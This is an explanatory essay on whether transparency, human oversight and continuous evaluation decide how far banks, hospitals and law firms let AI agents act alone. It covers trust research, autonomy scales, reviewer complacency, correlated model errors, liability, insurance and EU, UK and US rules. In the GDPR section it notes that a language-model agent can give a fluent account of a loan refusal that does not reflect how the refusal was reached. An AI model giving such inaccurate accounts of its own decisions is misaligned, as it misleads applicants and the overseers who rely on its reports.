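# Transparency, human oversight and continuous evaluation as conditions for adopting autonomous AI in finance, health and law

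## The claim that trust governs adoption, and the terms it uses

An autonomous AI system takes consequential actions, such as moving money or renewing a prescription, without a person approving each one. Many are AI agents, which are built on a language model, plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry out a task. Banks, hospitals and law firms have taken up AI quickly, but they mostly have a person review its output before it takes effect. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, among firms that fully answered the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy.

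A common view is that organisations decide how far to let AI act more by how much they trust it than by how capable it is, and that this trust depends on transparency, human oversight and continuous evaluation. If so, a hospital that wants to automate should spend its money on records, reviewers and monitoring, and would gain little by waiting for a better model.

### A strong form and a weak form

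The strong form of the claim is that AI systems are already good enough, and people hold back from adopting them for other reasons. The weak form is that a system has to do the task well, but doing so is not enough for people to let it act alone.

Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, and Thomas McKinlay, founder of the company Science Says, come close to the strong form. In a webinar summarised in Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn't Technology*, they argued that the bottleneck has moved from what agents can do to whether people are willing to use them. They listed three frictions: whether employees see the agent as competent, can trust it, and feel comfortable handing over control. The first is hard to reconcile with the strong form, because an employee who doubts an agent's competence may be right, in which case a better agent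 would remove the doubt. Puntoni and McKinlay also drew on interviews with leaders at Google, ServiceNow, Zapier and Workato, which all sell agents or the means to build them and so presumably have an interest in the view that the technology is ready.

Security vendors make their own version of this claim. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Dev Rishi of the security company Rubrik spent four months meeting executives from 180 companies and concluded that security and governance were the main obstacle to wider use of agents. About half the companies were still experimenting with agents, 13% were scaling them up, and none had reached what Rishi called autonomous AI. These counts are useful, but his conclusion deserves more caution because Rubrik sells security, and a consultancy that sells governance advice has the same incentive. At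 the same event, Chandhu Nair of the retailer Lowe's said shop staff had taken up an AI companion so fast because it was a good product. However, that companion supplies product knowledge, so its mistakes do little harm.

Mills (2026) states the weak form well in *The Mills Review*, commissioned by the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Mills sees firms delegating more to AI, though the limits of model performance and the continuing need for human oversight slow the process. The review also cites a measurement that shows why "capable" needs a precise definition. The length of software task that leading models could finish at about 50% reliability grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Despite this rapid progress, no bank would run its payments on a system that succeeds half the time. For a deployer, meaning the organisation that puts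 a system to use, capability has to mean reliability on the particular task it wants done.

The strong form would be hard to defend if firms that already had good controls kept refusing autonomy because of measured error rates, then granted it when a better model reduced the errors. The weak form implies that firms do not give wide autonomy to systems that do the job badly, or to capable systems that nobody can inspect, override or monitor, so examples of either would count against it.

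Any capable system that sits idle, however, seems to confirm that capability is "not sufficient", whatever the real reason for its idleness. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) point to a reason that has little to do with trust, which is that banks lack a clear definition of agentic AI and a way to gauge the return on it. A bank that cannot tell whether an agent pays for itself has reason to wait even if it trusts the agent completely. The weak form is therefore a claim about trust only if it predicts that adoption rises with transparency, oversight and evaluation when capability, cost and law stay the same.

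### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used definition of trust in organisational research. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. The definition was written for people and covers only parties that seem to act with volition, so it has to be loosened to apply to software. Without that condition, trust in an AI system is willingness to depend on a system whose failure would cause harm.

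The words about monitoring and control complicate the adoption claim. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation, which doesn't require trust if outside controls remove the risk. Their example is an employee who works smoothly with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. By the same reasoning, a bank uses an agent without trusting it very much if a clerk checks and approves every payment the agent prepares. Human approval might therefore be a substitute for trust more than a source of it, which could be tested by removing the clerk and seeing whether the bank still uses the agent.

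Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves to be relied on. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability applies easily to software. Benevolence and integrity apply at least partly to the provider, the company that built the system. For example, a hospital may consider an agent highly accurate and still worry about what the provider does with patients' data.

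Reliance is what people do, such as following or overriding an output, whatever they say they trust. The distinction between trust and reliance comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machinery. They treat trust as an attitude, a step earlier than the willingness in Mayer's definition. Beliefs about the automation shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The figure of 2% of British firms with broadly autonomous agents therefore measures reliance and is compatible with several levels of trust.

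Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A group of paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undercut the benefits of having them. More trust is therefore not always better. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept an automated output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

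Calibrating trust also depends on how finely people distinguish between a system's tasks. A hospital might be right to trust an agent to transcribe a consultation but not to set a dose. Financial firms may already be making similar distinctions. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm's summary of a global survey, describes specialised agents with built-in regulatory rules and risk limits, which firms can trust with more autonomy on well-defined, repeatable tasks.

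Mayer and colleagues warned that researchers who do not specify who trusts whom tend to shift from one party to another. Discussions of a "trust gap" in AI often make this shift. Puntoni and McKinlay are mainly concerned with employees, and Rishi with executives. Mills studies customers, who want trust, control and access to be right before they adopt AI agents for their finances. A bank's customers may be willing to let an agent act when the bank's risk officers are not, or the reverse.

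### Transparency, oversight and evaluation

Transparency covers several distinct practices, including disclosure, documentation and explanation. Disclosure means telling people that AI is being used, as when a bank tells loan applicants that software scores their applications. Documentation describes how the provider built and tested the system, for instance which patients' data a diagnostic tool was trained on and how often it erred on those patients. An explanation gives the basis for a particular output, such as the contract clauses on which a summary rests. Neither telling an applicant that software was used nor showing a lawyer the clauses behind one summary reveals how often the system makes errors.

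Some transparency also raises trust without making an agent more reliable. According to Wharton Human-AI Research, people find an agent more trustworthy when it gives precise numbers instead of rounded ones, though precise numbers can be just as wrong. The webinar's other advice, to tell users at the outset what the agent cannot do, is more likely to help them calibrate their trust, because it gives them grounds for trusting the agent on some tasks and not on others.

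Forms of human oversight differ mainly in timing. A person can approve an action beforehand, intervene while the system runs, or review what it did afterwards. Suppose an agent starts sending payments to the wrong account. Prior approval can stop the first payment, and live supervision can halt the run after a few. Later review will find all of them after the money has gone, which is good enough only if the bank can get it back. Mills therefore wants firms to choose based on the activity's risk and whether they can reverse the action.

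He adds that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or accept the model's output too readily. Better agents could make this worse, since a reviewer who almost never finds an error has less reason to look carefully. This makes the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a human reviewer endorses the system's decision, hard to interpret, because it rises both when the system improves and when the reviewer stops paying attention.

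Continuous evaluation repeats the pre-launch test of a system's performance after deployment and sets a rule for acting on the results. For example, a bank might suspend a fraud model if it misses more than a set share of confirmed frauds. The test is repeated to detect drift, a change in performance after deployment caused by changes in the data, the users, the setting or the system. Mills gives the examples of financial products, fraud patterns and consumer behaviour, which all change after the first test. Some newer models also keep learning from new data in use, so the system a firm is running is no longer quite the one it tested.

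Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, combine several of these elements in a three-pillar model. Transparency means that operators can watch an agent's work from start to finish and reconstruct it later. Accountability means that records tie each decision to the person or agent that made it. They would secure the third pillar, trustworthiness, through human oversight: approval thresholds, rules for escalating hard cases to a person, and fallbacks when something fails. Evaluation is not a separate pillar, but people should step back only as the agent's measured performance improves. This is a version of staged autonomy, which means reducing human review in steps as a system meets thresholds set in advance. It is modelled on the self-driving car, which moved from lane-keeping aids towards driving alone over years of supervised testing. Cheng, Cheng and Siu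 think finance, healthcare and law need this gradual approach most.

Their use of "trustworthiness" is odd because an unreliable agent could satisfy the pillar if its every action needed a signature. That arrangement might well be safe, but people would have no good reason to rely on the agent itself, or to remove the signature requirement yet. The framework is also an untested design proposal. The October version, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), applies it to a customer-service email agent and states that the example is neither a production deployment nor an empirical evaluation. One of the three authors works at a company, Inquiryon, and the group is developing software for running agents along these lines.

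### Degrees of autonomy

Statements about autonomous AI are hard to compare without a scale. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy. The British figure for broad autonomy was 2%. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted. Mills notes that "agentic" has also become a loose term, which some sellers apply to old rule-based workflows with very little autonomy.

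Mills borrows a five-step scale that describes autonomy by the role left to the human. The bank examples below follow those in the review, and the hospital and law-firm examples illustrate the same steps.

| Human role | Bank | Hospital | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: AI helps on request | Summarises the terms of an account | Summarises a patient's record | Summarises a contract |
| Collaborator: both plan and act | Compares savings products as the customer refines the criteria | Drafts a discharge plan while a nurse edits it | Searches case law while a lawyer redirects the search |
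| Consultant: AI leads, the human guides | Builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Proposes a treatment plan and asks the doctor about the patient's priorities | Drafts a negotiating position and asks what the client would concede |
| Approver: AI acts, the human signs off key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval | Prepares a prescription for a doctor to sign | Prepares a court filing for a lawyer to approve |
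| Observer: AI acts, the human monitors | Makes transfers within agreed limits and logs them | Renews prescriptions within agreed limits and logs them | Files routine documents within agreed limits and logs them |

Full autonomy begins at the bottom row, although an agent that needs approval only for key steps is already partly autonomous. Risk changes most between the last two rows. Up to that point, an attentive person can catch a mistake before it takes effect. In the last row, the person only observes, and depends on limits set in advance and on noticing in time if those limits are wrong. Mills does not expect every use to reach full autonomy, and thinks few parts of financial services will.

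### What sets a regulated sector apart

In a regulated sector, people and firms need a licence or authorisation to act, and a named person or firm is accountable for harm. A software maker can come to need authorisation as its software does more. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), technology companies could come under British financial regulation as their agents become able to arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

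Professionals in these sectors also owe duties to the people they serve. A doctor has to act in the patient's interest and a lawyer in the client's, even when a tool does the work. Finance has a counterpart in the consumer duty, which the FCA intends to apply to AI agents so that customers' interests come first. The regulator's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that it will also apply the senior managers regime, under which individual executives answer for wrongdoing (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, The Star, 2025). The vulnerability in Mayer's definition is therefore personal for executives, who risk their careers when they let an agent act, while the employee who finds the agent convenient may risk nothing. Gerut reported that Rakesh Jain, who runs AI engineering at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, wants doctors to validate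 everything before any action is taken.

Finally, supervisors can stop the activity. A financial regulator can restrict a firm's permissions, and medical and legal regulators can suspend a practitioner's right to practise. A deployer therefore has to satisfy someone outside the organisation who gains nothing from the time the agent saves. British financial firms seem to accept this oversight. None of the firms Mills consulted argued for changing the senior managers regime's model of accountability, though many were still working out how to comply with it as they automated more.

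## Why a capable system may still not be allowed to act

Suppose an organisation is deciding whether an agent should pay supplier invoices without anyone approving each payment. A rough estimate of what it stands to gain is:

Net value per case = saving − (error rate × cost of an error) − cost of review

Suppose an agent that processes invoices saves $20 of staff time per case, and an error costs $2,000. If the organisation knows that the agent errs in 0.5% of cases, errors cost $10 per case on average, and automation saves a net $10. If the organisation instead sees a 10% chance that the true rate is 5%, perhaps because its invoices differ from those in the provider's tests, the expected error rate rises to 0.95% and the expected net saving falls to $1. The agent may be exactly as good as before, but the organisation's uncertainty about the error rate has reduced the expected saving by $9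 per case.

| Situation | Net value per case |
|---|---|
| Known error rate of 0.5% | +$10.00 |
| 10% chance that the rate is 5% | +$1.00 |
| Same uncertainty, plus a $5 review that catches 60% of errors | +$7.40 |
| Same uncertainty, plus a $5 review that catches 20% of errors | −$0.20 |
| Same uncertainty, plus a free and perfect test before launch | +$9.00 |
| Same uncertainty, with both possible error rates halved | +$10.50 |

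The test corrects no errors, but it lets the organisation reject an agent with a 5% error rate, which would lose $80 per case. The other 90% of the time, the organisation launches and gains $10, so the average gain is $9. A real test costs money and needs many cases when errors are rare. Continuous evaluation lets the organisation make this choice again later, in case the error rate has changed.

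Oversight limits the loss from the errors that remain. At these prices, a reviewer has to catch about 26% of errors to justify the $5 cost. Transparency has no separate term in the calculation, but it affects the other terms. An explanation that raised the reviewer's catch rate from 20% to 60% would be worth $7.60 per case. Documentation that gave good reason to lower the estimated chance of the bad error rate from 10% to 5% would raise the value without review from $1 to $5.50.

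Halving the error rates is worth slightly more here than a free and perfect test, and this organisation would gain a lot by waiting for a better model. Other numbers would change that ranking, but the error rate always affects the result, which counts against the strong form of the claim.

### What happens to the reviewer

The sum uses a fixed catch rate, but automation can lower it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered operators who supervise automated industrial plants and take over when something goes wrong. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then does the hardest parts of the job with the least practice. Skills fade with disuse, and the operator needs them most when the plant behaves abnormally.

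Monitoring an automated plant is also difficult. Vigilance research found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer runs the plant because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may need the most investment in training operators.

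The half-hour limit probably matters most for people who supervise agents live. A clerk can take an hour over a loan file, which doesn't change in the meantime. Loss of skill is harder to avoid. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) argues that a credit analyst who hasn't exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent. The three researchers, who work at Santander's AI lab, want banks to measure reviewers' competence before automating and to retest it on realistic cases.

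Skilled reviewers may also have little reason to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. Checking takes effort, with diminishing returns, and the worker weighs that effort against a personal stake in the outcome that differs from the employer's. Suppose the $2,000 error is only as bad for the invoice reviewer as losing $200. A check that catches 60% of errors then saves the reviewer $1.14 per case on average, so a reviewer who values the effort of checking at $5 will approve payments without looking.

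In the model, a tiny difference in a worker's ability to check can determine whether they check carefully or not at all, and a better AI can leave the employer worse off because some workers stop checking. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that training reviewers to resist automation bias will achieve little where their incentives are wrong.

### Errors that repeat

A system with a positive average gain per invoice can still carry a risk of large losses. Over 100,000 invoices, independent errors roughly even out, but uncertainty about the error rate doesn't, because whichever rate is true applies to every invoice. The average gain of $1 combines a 90% chance of making about $1 million with a 10% chance of losing about $8 million. An organisation that couldn't absorb that loss would be right to refuse to let the system act, even though the average is positive.

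One remedy is to have a second company's model check the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how independent such a check would be, using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A model used as a judge also overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

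*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that some of this agreement may only reflect how hard the questions are, since separate models can all succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones. That matters for explaining the correlation, but less for a bank choosing a checker, because a second model that fails on the same hard cases will miss many of the first one's errors whatever the reason. The second model would still be of some use, since even when both models were wrong, they disagreed about 40% of the time, and a disagreement is enough to send a case to a person.

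Other errors cannot be seen in any single case. In a simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, 200 software components assessed loan applicants from two equally creditworthy groups. One group had sparse credit records, so the estimates of its creditworthiness were noisier, and the components marked applicants down for uncertainty. Every component passed its fairness check every time because it gave applicants with the same score the same decision, yet the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

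The simulation demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often this happens in real lending. It shows why a reviewer cannot replace evaluation. Someone approving these loans one by one would have found nothing wrong, while a monitor that compared approval rates across the groups and could restrict the components kept the gap to about 5 points.

### Who pays, and who takes the blame

The organisation may not bear the whole $2,000. If half of it falls on suppliers who never recover the money, the unreviewed agent is worth $10.50 to the organisation, exactly as much as if its error rates had halved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this danger is general. It predicts that people's capacity to check what agents do will limit the economy more than intelligence will, but that firms may still profit from deploying agents that nobody has checked, because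 they keep the gains and others share the risk. A firm's own calculation can therefore lead it to deploy agents recklessly as well as to hold them back too cautiously.

Liability law is supposed to make whoever caused the harm pay for it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36% blamed the AI system itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the system. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant responses, depending on how the researchers counted it, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The shift could still matter a great deal to victims, because one American doctrine,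 contributory negligence, bars a victim who is even slightly at fault from recovering anything.

Professionals who must approve a system's actions also weigh the risk to themselves. A doctor who approves an agent's prescriptions may see little of the saving and could lose a licence over an error. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

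One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, had to fly by hand. American news coverage focused on their confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish doesn't think the blame always falls on the operators. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer and its software were blamed, because the technicians couldn't see the fault.

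*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people assign responsibility for errors in bank lending. Participants considered a two-member team whose mistake had no clear culprit. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The paper also cites earlier research in which people blamed AI more than a human for the same error. Both findings could be true if people blame a machine when it acts alone but shift some of that blame to a human who works with it.

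If so, a signature is useful to an organisation even when the signer catches very few errors. The reviewer who caught 20% of errors turned a gain of $1 into a loss of $0.20. But if the signature also shifts a tenth of the remaining cost from the organisation to the reviewer, the organisation gains $1.32, more than the $1 it gains without review. Oversight could then increase adoption while barely making the system safer.

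An organisation may also reject a good system because it fears blame. Suppose the clerks who now pay the invoices make errors in 1% of cases, at $2,000 each. Replacing them with an agent that errs in 0.5% of cases saves $20 per invoice in staff time and reduces the average cost of errors from $20 to $10, a total gain of $30. But regulators and newspapers may treat an agent's mistake as a scandal even if they would treat a clerk's as routine, and nobody sues over the errors that an unused system would have prevented. If each of the agent's errors costs the organisation more than $8,000 as a result, it is rational to refuse the agent even though the agent would halve the number of errors.

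Fear of blame is a serious alternative to lack of trust as an explanation, because an organisation may believe every figure in the agent's test results and still not allow it to act. Better evidence would then help only if it changed who gets blamed. It might, since a record of careful testing is some defence after an accident, but the same record can also prove that the organisation knew about the errors.

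### Licensing, audit and insurance

People routinely depend on experts they cannot judge. Patients rarely know how good their surgeon is, but a licensing board has examined the surgeon and can end their career. Investors rely on auditors to check accounts they will never see. Insurers stake their own money on an estimate of the risk, so they have reason to insist on precautions. In 1896, for example, American fire insurers founded the association that still drafts much of the country's fire code.

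Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* whether AI should need a licence to practise medicine. American regulators have cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, and a bill then before Congress would have let AI prescribe without human sign-off. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, outlines how licensing might work. Digital boards would handle complaints, publish disciplinary records, and suspend or revoke licences. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for a system with a restricted licence, and the developer for one with more autonomy. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* reports that the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel and two co-authors have endorsed licensing,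 particularly for systems that carry out tasks without human supervision.

The analogy with doctors is imperfect. A doctor changes slowly and makes mistakes with one patient at a time, while a single update could change how a model treats patients in every hospital that uses it. A board might also hesitate to suspend the model's licence, because that would withdraw it from all those hospitals at once. Software presumably doesn't fear losing a licence as a doctor does, so the developer has to face the threat instead. The proposal therefore depends on moving liability to developers as autonomy rises.

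Insurance is currently the least reliable substitute for personal knowledge of an AI system. Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from American business liability policies, and reports that a lawyer sees a growing number of insurers filing to use them. State regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS gives two main reasons why insurers want these exclusions. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or how well they control them, so they can't tell good risks from bad. They also rely on losses being roughly independent, but one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. Francis-Pike,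 Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, add that an AI tool's repeated error might count as one claim or as many under a professional liability policy.

CSIS's description of insurance as the most important de facto regulator of American AI deployment seems premature. Most existing policies still cover AI, and some insurers that obtained the right to exclude it, such as AIG, have no current plans to do so. Exclusions therefore can't explain much of the caution firms have shown so far, though they could add to it when policies come up for renewal. Losing coverage would matter a lot to deployers, because AI providers typically cap their own liability at a year's fees.

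CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify firms' AI controls, which would give insurers a basis for pricing the risk. These auditors would have to examine whole workflows, since each component in the lending simulation passed its own check, and they could not safely rely on another model to judge the results. A small market for such insurance already exists. The reinsurer Munich Re covers the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, but specialist policies like this pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

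## What the rules in finance and medicine require

Auditors and supervisors need a standard for judging AI systems. The European Union has written a detailed one into law for credit scoring but postponed it until December 2027. American bank regulators publish guidance, but banks don't have to follow it and it doesn't cover AI agents. Britain relies on the general duties of managers and firms, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines medical devices one at a time. None of these regimes bans autonomous systems outright, but they differ a lot in what a deployer must show before using one.

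### A credit scorer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. An annex lists high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Some listed systems can be exempt from these duties because they only do a minor preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a credit scorer can't use it.

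If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, which uses it to decide loan applications, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own system has the duties of both.

Article 13 requires the company, as provider, to design the scorer so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The company must also supply instructions that give the scorer's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions might state that the scorer misjudges applicants with short credit histories more often than others. They must also describe any features of the scorer that help to explain a score, but Article 13 doesn't require an explanation for every score.

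Applicants never see these instructions, but Article 26 requires the bank to tell them that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If a decision seriously harms an applicant, Article 86 lets them ask the bank to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the scorer so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, disregard or reverse a score, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. How much oversight the scorer needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

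Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan. The Act requires that kind of check only for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As far as the AI Act is concerned, a credit-scoring system could therefore refuse loans on its own, as long as competent people monitor it and can overrule it.

The clause on automation bias is probably the weakest part of Article 14. Showing that a provider warned reviewers about the bias is far easier than showing that the reviewers resist it. The invoice reviewer in the earlier example could know all about automation bias and still have too little at stake to check. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

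Article 26 puts the remaining duties on the bank. The bank must follow the instructions, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the scorer's logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement could matter a lot in practice, because a credit analyst who needs a manager's permission to overturn a score doesn't really have authority. If the bank has reason to think the scorer poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the scorer and inform the provider and the authorities.

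The bank also has to monitor how the scorer operates, but it meets this duty under the Act if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Article 26 may therefore add less monitoring for banks than it seems to.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the scorer's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still complies with the Act. Much of that data will have to come from the bank, which knows which borrowers repaid. But if the scorer refuses 1,000 applicants and 200 of them would have repaid, the bank has no record of those 200 errors because it never lent to them. The scorer can therefore refuse more and more applicants who would have repaid, even as its default figures improve. Monitoring could detect this only if the bank lent to some applicants whom the scorer would refuse, or found out whether refused applicants repaid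 other lenders.

The Act doesn't set an error rate at which the provider must withdraw the scorer. Other articles require the provider to correct, disable or recall a system that no longer complies, but the standard for accuracy is "appropriate", and the provider largely decides what that means. Monitoring under Article 72 therefore counts as continuous evaluation only if the provider's plan includes a threshold and a rule for acting on it.

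A provider or deployer that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. Systems that are high-risk because of how people use them now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. They include systems for credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. AI that forms part of a product already subject to EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The main example in healthcare is medical devices that an outside body must certify.

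A scoring system already in service when the duties take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. This gives banks a reason to launch a system early and then avoid changing it significantly, even though the law is about monitoring and correcting AI.

### What a refused applicant can demand

European lenders have to explain their decisions even before 2027, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

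The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 made it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions.

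The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

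The judgment matters for human oversight because the Court looked at what lenders do with a score and gave little weight to the fact that someone else formally makes the decision. By the same reasoning, a process may still fall under Article 22 if its reviewer endorses 99% of an agent's recommendations. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers reach their own conclusions, so a bank would want other evidence that they do.

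In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

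The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. A lender could say, for instance, that it would have approved the application if the person's monthly income had been €300 higher. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

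Such an explanation lets an applicant spot a wrong income figure or decide what to change before applying again, but it doesn't show how often the scorer is wrong about people like them. The "actually applied" requirement is also hard for an agent built on a language model to meet, because the agent can write a fluent account of why it refused a loan that may not describe the process that led to the refusal. Changing one fact in the application and running the agent again would be better evidence, if the agent gives consistent answers.

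### American guidance that leaves out agents

SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was the main American guidance on how banks should test their models from 2011 to 2026. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a simple spreadsheet.

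SR 26-2 keeps three practices from the earlier guidance that are relevant to oversight and evaluation. One is effective challenge, in which objective experts criticise the model and get it changed where necessary. They need enough expertise to find the faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get the changes made. This is human oversight of the model as a whole, and it could catch a gap between groups like the one in the lending simulation.

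Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the scorer predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, and 5% do. If the bank has set its error limit at one percentage point, it should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the scorer. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. For example, a scorer that did well when interest rates were low might need rechecking after they rise.

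Banks should also consider risk across all their models, including shared data or assumptions that could make several of them fail together. This addresses correlated errors better than validating each model separately. Models from outside vendors need validation and monitoring too, even though the vendor may withhold the code and data. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using it earlier, with limits or closer monitoring in the meantime.

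A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's existing risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. This is awkward for lending, because a statistical model that scores a loan application falls under well-developed testing principles, while an agent that reads the same application and recommends a refusal doesn't.

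Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the reasons in a speech soon afterwards, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She said supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance in ways that went beyond its original purpose. She thought that fast-moving technologies might need a different approach, and that guidance should not stop banks from engaging with new tools. But an OCC report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) lists poor explainability among the problems of advanced AI, along with validation methods that the industry is still working out.

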